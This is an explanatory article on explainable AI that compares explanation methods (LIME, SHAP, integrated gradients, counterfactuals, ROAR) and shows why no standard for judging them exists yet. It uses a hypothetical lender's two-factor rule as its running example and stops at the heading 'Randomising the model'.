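# Standards for explaining AI decisions: why no explanation method is established and how such methods could be evaluated

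## What it means to explain an AI decision, and what a standard would add

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show why an AI system produced a given output. This is difficult because most current systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A programmer who wrote a rule for granting loans could point to the line that caused a refusal, but nobody chose the millions of numbers in a neural network for reasons that could be given to the applicant. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, but they have not agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications on metrics for explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use.

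Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, because either their errors do little harm or long use has shown that they work. Explanation matters, they argue, where people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A lender can measure how often its model predicts default correctly, but it cannot list in advance every way the model might discriminate, so somebody has to examine what the decisions are based on.

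### Who asks for an explanation

Several people may ask why a loan was refused, and they want to know different things. The applicant wants to know whether she can contest the refusal, or what she would have to change. The loan officer has minutes to decide whether to confirm or override the model's output. The developer has days to look for faults to repair. An auditor may want to know whether the model treats some group of applicants worse than others, rather than why this applicant was refused.

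Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of a model's general behaviour global. The applicant needs a local explanation, and the auditor mostly needs a global one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes two questions the applicant might have, "why not" (why the output differs from the one she expected) and "how to be that" (what would produce the other output), and an answer to one may not answer the other.

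These needs can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formal, exhaustive documentation that regulators and auditors may want with the simplicity that end-users look for. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), researchers designed explanation methods primarily to help data scientists improve their models. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions want to know, states that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

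### A lender's rule

A hypothetical example helps show how the methods differ. A lender's model refuses an applicant only if she has both high debt and a short credit history, and this applicant has both.

| Debt | Credit history | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short | Refuse |
| High | Long | Approve |
| Low | Short | Approve |
| Low | Long | Approve |

Real credit models use many more inputs, but this one's complete rule is visible, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

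### The families of explanation methods

A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. Examples are a short scorecard or the table above. The literature calls such models "inherently interpretable". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, prefer them where feasible, but note that large language models and many other modern systems have no known readable form. For those systems, the only option is often a post-hoc explanation, which comes from analysing the model after training.

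Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map laid over the picture. For the refused applicant, one method might assign half of the refusal to her debt and half to her credit history. Another might give each of them full weight, because changing either one would have reversed the decision. The two answers differ because the methods define "share" differently, and both definitions are sensible.

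A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Either low debt or a long credit history would have got her the loan, so two such explanations are true here. If the lender sends her only one, it should be the one about debt, since she can pay down a debt but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen.

Other methods look inside the model. Concept-based methods search a network's internal activity for patterns that match ideas people recognise, such as indebtedness. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active "features" that people can try to label. Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace the computation step by step. In a network that had learned the lender's rule, it might find one component that responds to high debt, one that responds to a short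 history, and one that becomes active only when both of the others do.

Language models allow another kind of explanation, because they can write out reasons in ordinary prose. The text that such a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. It takes almost no effort to obtain and reads like an argument, but *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that it can leave out factors that strongly affected the answer. For example, a language model that screens loan applications could write a fluent paragraph about debt and never mention credit history, even though the refusal depended on both.

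### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Much of the argument about these methods relies on two terms from the research literature, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two and that most did not say which one they were measuring.

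Suppose the lender's letter gives low income as the reason for the refusal. The applicant believes it, takes a second job, and applies again with the same debt and short credit history, but is refused again. The explanation was plausible but didn't reflect how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

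An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain how a model classified it. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible and distrust it when the highlighting looks silly, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlighted words played no part in the classification. The system would still score well in an experiment that measured only the users' success.

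An explanation can also be faithful but useless, as a printout of every number in a neural network would be to someone who has been refused a loan. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to act on.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who receives it. "Refused because of high debt" gives only half of the lender's rule. That is enough for the applicant, who can get the loan by paying down her debt. But it could mislead an auditor into thinking that the lender refuses everyone with high debt, when it approves those with long histories.

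Whether a person has understood an explanation is a separate question from whether it is true or useful. Researchers often test understanding through simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output. Someone who has understood "high debt and short history" can predict the decision on the next applicant, while someone who only finds the letter convincing may not be able to.

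Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for graded measures that could show when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. A standard would need such a measure and a decision about how much faithfulness is enough.

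### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is, and their scheme is still one of the most widely used in the field.

The most demanding level tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, loan officers would review applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count how many wrong decisions the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also call for comparing the system's explanations with those people write for one another. These experiments directly test whether the system serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive.

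At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. They may also receive an explanation and an input, and either predict the model's output, which measures simulatability, or say what would have to change for the output to change.

The level of evaluation that requires the fewest resources involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the quality of an explanation. Brevity is a typical proxy, but it can favor incomplete explanations. For the lender's rule, it would rank "high debt" above "high debt and short history", although the longer version is the complete one. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. They also accepted proxies for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.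 They left open which proxies suit which real applications.

The scheme's expensive experiments can roughly be treated as better versions of its cheap scores for measuring usefulness, but not for measuring faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary", as Jacovi and Goldberg put it. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heat map for a picture that a model has labelled "bird". If the map highlights an unexpected part of the picture, a viewer cannot tell whether the model is relying on the wrong thing or the model is sound and the map is wrong. A map that highlights the bird can also mislead, since a faulty method can produce a reassuring map for a faulty model.

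### Kinds of standard

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus for common and repeated use. Standards serve quite different purposes, and the differences matter for explaining AI decisions.

A terminology standard defines words, so that two companies that both report "feature attribution" mean the same thing. A process standard sets out what an organisation must do. For example, it could require a lender to record who receives explanations, who reviews them and how often. The lender could comply fully and still send letters that wrongly give income as the reason for a decision.

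The remaining two kinds of standard apply to the explanation itself. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular on how US federal agencies should choose standards, defines a prescriptive standard as one that specifies how to meet a requirement, and a performance standard as one that states the required results and leaves the method open. A prescriptive standard might require every lender to use one named attribution method with fixed settings. A performance standard might require that explanations enable nine out of ten loan officers to predict the model's next decision, using any method the lender chooses. Under the circular, agencies should prefer performance standards where feasible.

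The obstacle to a performance standard for explanations is feasibility, because such a standard needs an agreed measurement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, made this point about AI in general. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST, 2024) says that process standards are especially important while the metrics for performance standards are missing. Those metrics were mostly missing at the time. By NIST's count, 3 of the 28 projects that the main international AI standards committee had published by June 2024 dealt with measurement.

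NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), reissued in April 2025 with only minor editorial changes, puts explainability in the least ready of its three groups of topics, where a standard would help but "significant foundational work" remains. According to NIST, nobody has established by experiment how much the existing techniques help, or for what purposes. NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may be counterproductive or even incoherent. It also grants that a standard can come too late, after the technology has moved on, and suggests guidelines and technical reports as a quicker and less binding substitute in the meantime.

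A sound performance standard would let an auditor compare two lenders on the same test. At present a lender can choose both its explanation method and the metric used to judge it, so it is free to pick a metric on which the method does well. A common test would not necessarily improve the explanations that applicants receive, and few people are equipped to check whether it does. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, finds no shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals.

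### Why thermometers have agreed tests

Explanations of AI decisions lack the kind of standard that exists for temperature. Pure gold freezes at 1,337.33 kelvin, so a laboratory can check a high-temperature thermometer against that value. NIST's *Kelvin* describes the international scale of 1990, which has 17 such reference points, all natural states that any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce. The scale also specifies which types of thermometer to use and how to determine values between the points.

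For explanations, the counterpart of freezing gold would be ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the real reasons for an output. Anyone can get this for the lender's rule by reading the table. A large neural network usually has no such table, which is why people want an explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

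Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests, and each is open to doubt. Some tests assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, although a neural network could refuse exactly the same applicants as the lender's table but compute the answer differently. Others assume that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. Tests of heat maps often assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. The lender's rule breaks that assumption, since high debt matters only when the credit history is short.

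One fair objection is that the early makers of thermometers had no independent knowledge of temperature either. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, compares thermometers filled with different liquids. They all agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, but when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26, and nobody could look up which was right. Scientists nevertheless arrived at a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, one thing philosophers now ask of any measurement is that different instruments give mutually consistent results.

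That route is harder for explanations, because two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The statements about the applicant's debt and her credit history differ, but both are true of the model. Psychology may be the closer parallel. Psychologists can't observe anxiety or language ability directly, so they calibrate their questionnaires against statistical models of how people answer. According to the Encyclopedia, this kind of calibration yields repeatable results but is often only a first step towards full measurement. Researchers on explanations can make some fixed points by building models around a rule they already know, as with the lender. A method that fails to recover the planted rule is clearly faulty, but one that recovers it may still fail on a network whose rules nobody knows.

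## What mathematics shows about explanations of single decisions

Working through the lender's rule by hand shows exactly how explanation methods arrive at different answers. The first input is 1 for high debt and 0 for low debt, and the second is 1 for a short credit history and 0 for a long one. The model f gives 1 (refuse) for the applicant (1, 1) and 0 (approve) for the other three combinations.

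### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the case of interest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The program makes altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off at random, such as words in a text, and runs the model on each copy z. It then gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x:

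π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

The user sets σ, which controls how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

Here z′ records which parts of the original are still present, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum with a limited number of terms, and the weights are the explanation.

For the refused applicant, switching a trait off means replacing it with low debt or a long history. Suppose the program tries all four combinations once, and a copy with one trait switched off counts half as much as the original. The best fit then gives debt and history 0.4 each. If those copies count as much as the original, each trait gets 0.33, and in a very narrow neighbourhood each gets almost 0.5. These weights differ only because σ changed, since the model stayed the same. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged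 that a model may be too irregular near the case for any weighted sum to represent it faithfully, and suggested reporting how well the sum fits.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing joint earnings among players. The players here are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. With n inputs, the share of input i is

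φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be fixed one at a time. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

The first baseline is an applicant with neither trait. Giving this applicant only one of the refused applicant's traits leaves the output at 0, and giving both raises it to 1. Debt therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. History's share is also 0.5, for the same reason.

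Now replace the baseline applicant with a population in which 10% have high debt and 90% have a short history, independently of each other.

| Traits fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| High debt | 0.90 |
| Short history | 0.10 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Debt adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, which averages to 0.855. History adds 0.01 or 0.10, which averages to 0.055. The two averages add up to 0.91, the difference between this refusal, counted as 1, and the average refusal rate of 0.09. Debt accounts for most of the total because it distinguishes her from other applicants, most of whom also have short histories.

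In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The shares and a base value must add up to the output. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. The proof applies once somebody has defined "absent", which can be done in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee average over people who match the applicant on the fixed inputs, but they often simplify by treating the inputs as independent. If everyone with high debt had a short history, v(high debt) would be 1 when averaging over matching people, but still 0.9 when treating the inputs as independent.

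### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients applies to models whose output varies smoothly with the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The program moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. Along the way it adds up how strongly the output F responds to each input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

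The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The lender's table doesn't cover inputs between 0 and 1, so the result depends on what a network outputs for them. For a network that multiplies the two inputs, the result is 0.5 for each trait. Another network multiplies the square of the debt input by the history input. It makes the same four decisions, but the result is 0.67 for debt and 0.33 for history.

Sundararajan and colleagues also defended their method, integrated gradients, with axioms, and conceded that Shapley values satisfy the same ones if averaging over several paths is allowed. Their example is a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023)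 report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class. People writing a standard could not choose between the two methods from such proofs alone, because they would first have to choose the axioms.

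### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change that produces a desired output y′. Their program minimises the following over x′, the altered input, while raising λ until the output is close enough to y′:

λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

For the distance d, they suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people, and adding up the results. This favours changes to a few inputs, especially ones that vary a lot. The distance needs adjusting for yes-or-no traits, whose median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the people share a value.

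Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving an attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They trained a network to predict law students' grades from test scores, earlier grades and race. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed the students' race, while those for white students did not.

### One refusal, several correct answers

| Explanation | High debt | Short history |
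|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with an applicant with neither trait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, compared with the population | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| Counterfactual | Changing it is enough | Changing it is enough |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The first row divides up the difference between this applicant and one with neither trait, and the second does the same for her and the average applicant. The third lists what would get her the loan. If she reads the 0.055 as an answer to the third question, she will wrongly conclude that a longer history would hardly help.

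Even the equal split can mislead her. Suppose a stricter lender refuses anyone with high debt or a short history. When she is compared with an applicant who has neither trait, the shares are again 0.5 each. Paying down her debt would be enough at the first lender, but at the stricter one she would also need a longer history. She can't tell from these shares which lender she is dealing with. Comparing her with the population does distinguish the two lenders, because the stricter lender's shares are then 0.045 each.

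### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in PNAS. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

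The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second assumption. The theorem does not apply to the lender's table, which has only two values per trait, but it can apply to a model that uses income in dollars.

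A model that uses only income illustrates the proof. Completeness then requires income's share to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. One can give the average any value by changing the model's scores at other incomes while keeping them fixed near hers. For example, two models might both give her an approval score of 0.6 and have an average of 0.5, so income gets a share of 0.1 in both. Near her income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls, so she cannot tell from the 0.1 whether a raise would help her.

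If a test uses only the attribution to tell two such behaviours apart, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same applies to a share of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

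The theorem is about the worst case, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could be used to tell in which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

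The theorem does not rule out methods designed for one stated question. Gradients reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will show whether the output is sensitive to an input. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. In the refused applicant's case, a single run with her debt set to low would be enough to show which of the two lenders she faces.

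### No single best approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a common version of SHAP, all fit a weighted sum to the model around one case. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

For the lender's rule, the sum "debt + history − 1" matches the model exactly for the refused applicant and for the two applicants who differ from her in one trait. For an applicant with neither trait, it gives −1, where the model gives 0. Other weights can reduce that error, but only by creating errors for other applicants. Any weighted sum, even with a constant added, is off by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four applicants.

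Han and colleagues prove that whenever a model is more complicated than its explanation, the explanation fails in the neighbourhood of some input, however well it fits another neighbourhood. Its error at that input is at least as large as the largest error of the best simple model. Nobody can therefore name the best explanation without first naming the neighbourhood.

The theorem places no limit on a model that is a weighted sum, because the best simple model then makes no errors. Han and colleagues base a test on this exception. If a model is simple enough for the explanation to match it exactly, the method should recover that model. A standards body could adopt this test fairly easily, because it works with a planted rule.

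### What the recipient already knows

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the most general recent result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026. They consider a recipient who knows what kind of model the lender uses. From the decision, she can rule out every model of that kind that would have decided differently, and from the explanation, she can also rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it further excludes at least one pattern of decisions on a random sample of other people.

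This standard is easy to meet, because learning about a tiny region around the applicant is enough. Yet SHAP does not meet it for decision trees (models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) of unlimited depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one feature. A deep tree can put each person on any finite list into a tiny branch of their own and give them any decision, without changing her SHAP values. If the number of questions is limited, the tree cannot have enough branches to do this, and SHAP becomes informative.

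Gradients are likewise informative only when they cannot change too quickly. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest change that would reverse the decision, because the applicant then knows that everyone who differs from her by less would also be refused. The searches used in practice find a nearby change but rarely guarantee that it is the nearest, and without that guarantee the counterfactual is uninformative for complex models. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

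Günther and colleagues assume that the recipient of an explanation rules out only what is impossible. A recipient who also drew probable conclusions might learn more, but they leave that case, and models of text and images, to future work. They recommend adding facts about the model to the explanation, such as how complex or stable it is. The lender, for example, could state that its model uses at most two questions.

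### Retrained models and rival mechanisms

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model, but lenders retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies overall rankings of inputs rather than explanations of single decisions. It gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. Two equally good models can rank income and debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or treat the two inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. This suits an auditor studying the lender's general practice, but not an applicant who needs to know about the one model that refused her.

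Looking inside a single network may not settle the question either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could search it exhaustively for mechanisms.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and on average could read each one as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.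 In further experiments with networks of different sizes, no network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four tasks. They note that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

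Related work suggests that the matching test can be too easy to pass. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated. Experiments in the paper reached over 80% agreement even on networks with random, untrained weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats such a match as necessary for a valid explanation and calls for further theory to supplement it.

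Whether rival mechanisms matter depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be judged by whether it helps people predict or control the model's behaviour, without requiring it to be the only one. If two mechanisms both imply that low debt leads to approval, the applicant loses nothing by not knowing which is real. A developer who wants to repair one component needs to know, because the two mechanisms may involve different neurons.

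### Agreement among methods

Since there is usually no ground truth to check an explanation against, agreement between several methods could be a reason to trust it. Schuster and Boge (2025) develop this idea in *How can we trust opaque systems?* They require methods with the same goal to give nearly the same explanation for the same decision, and different explanations for clearly different decisions or models. Each method must also give similar explanations for similar cases. They concede that methods can agree on a wrong explanation, and leave it to future experiments to measure how closely agreement correlates with correctness.

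Agreement between methods is convincing when we expect them to make different mistakes. Han and colleagues weaken that expectation by showing that eight popular methods are versions of one procedure. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof weakens it further. Every complete and linear method gives the same misleading share for the models they construct, so SHAP and integrated gradients can agree exactly and both be useless for deciding what to change. The two lenders are a small example. For simple networks that implement their rules, both methods give 0.5 and 0.5 at either lender, but the applicant who pays down her debt is still refused at the stricter one.

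This case violates Schuster and Boge's second requirement, because two clearly different models get the same explanation. But an auditor would notice the violation only if they thought to compare the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method when the class of models is rich. These methods can therefore meet the requirement only in a weaker form that allows exceptions, which Schuster and Boge also offer.

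Disagreement between methods is also weak evidence, as the table of correct answers for the refused applicant shows. Methods often disagree in practice, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is informative only if they compute the same quantity. It proposes checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then that they treat absent inputs the same way and use the same baseline, and then how much error comes from approximation. A faithfulness score does not by itself settle a disagreement, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

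Agreement is most useful for checking the arithmetic. If two programs that should both compute the population-based Shapley value return 0.855 and 0.7 for the applicant's debt, at least one has a bug or needs more samples. If both return 0.855, the lender can be more confident in the number, but it still has to decide whether that number is an answer to the applicant's question.

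## Automated tests of feature attributions

Data scientists who use explanation methods at work often get conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

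Nearly all of those interviewed thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which inputs came out on top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of disagreement on these habits. The simplest is the fraction of inputs that two explanations, A and B, share among their k most important:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

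Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that explanations of the same prediction often disagreed. They then showed conflicting pairs to 24 data scientists and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

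Researchers have designed automated tests to help people choose better among feature attribution methods. Each test computes a proxy metric, usually for faithfulness, so it cannot show whether a person understands an explanation or can use it. Most come from work on images, where an attribution is a heat map with one number per pixel.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

If an explanation has found the inputs that mattered most, removing them first should change the output quickly. *RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced an attribution method of the same name, turns this idea into a short program. The program sets the most important pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and records the model's output h after each step until the image is blank. With n steps and straight lines between the recorded points, the score is the area under the curve:

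d = (1/n) · Σ ( h(i−1) + h(i) ) / 2

In the deletion test, a low score is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of an albatross with a score of 0.27, which roughly means that the model stops recognising the bird once 27% of the pixels are gone. This reading is exact only if the output stays at 1 until that point and then drops to 0. The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy and restores the real pixels, most important first, so a high score is good.

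The refused loan applicant's case has only two inputs to delete, her debt and her short credit history. One explanation might rank the debt first, and another might rank the credit history first.

| Deleted first | Outputs when the replacement is low debt or a long history | Score | Outputs when the replacement is averaged over the population | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.32 |
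| History | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0.90, 0.09 | 0.72 |

With the first kind of replacement, removing either trait reverses the refusal, so both explanations get the same score. The test therefore cannot distinguish "debt mattered most" from "both mattered equally". The insertion test has the same problem, because the output stays at 0 until both traits are back.

The second kind of replacement uses the population from the earlier example, in which 10% of people have high debt and 90% have a short history. It typically replaces her debt with a low one, but her history with one just as short. The explanation that ranks debt first now scores clearly better, although the model and the explanations are the same. This version of the test still uses only the order of the inputs, so shares of 0.855 and 0.055 would get the same score as shares of 0.51 and 0.49.

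Replacement is harder for images, because there is no colour that means "absent". Evaluators use black, the average colour, random colours or a blur, but the model may not have been trained on images altered in this way. Its output may then fall because the image is unlike its training data, even if the replaced pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of intact test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

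### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their own test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), around this observation:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top t percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other values of t, training several networks for each.

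The further accuracy falls, the better the method has identified the informative pixels. To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 were informative, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. In a test without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until the 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

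They then ran ROAR on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and no better than an edge filter, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

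ROAR assumes that a retrained model's accuracy shows what the original model relied on. This assumption can fail when inputs are redundant, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the lender's records also contain monthly repayments, which rise and fall exactly with debt. If the original model used only debt, removing debt would not lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the retrained model could use the repayments instead. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant input is gone.

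An explanation that contains no information about the model can also get a high ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) proves this with a small example. In lending terms, suppose debt is the best predictor of default. A lender that gives debt as the reason in every letter would then score well on ROAR even if its model ignored debt, because removing debt makes default harder for any new model to predict.

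Song and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They blurred attribution maps with two simple filters that had no access to the model and so could not add information about it. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. On ROAD, a later test designed to fix some of ROAR's faults, the counts were 76 and 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR result.

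The probable reason is that scattered holes in a photograph are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a large hole can hide the whole object. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs, choosing the pixels at random rather than with a model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that won their test tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' lead may come from the shape of their maps.

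ROAR also needs many training runs and access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), it scores a method as a whole and cannot assess a single map. The refused applicant therefore could not use it to check her own letter.

### Randomising the model

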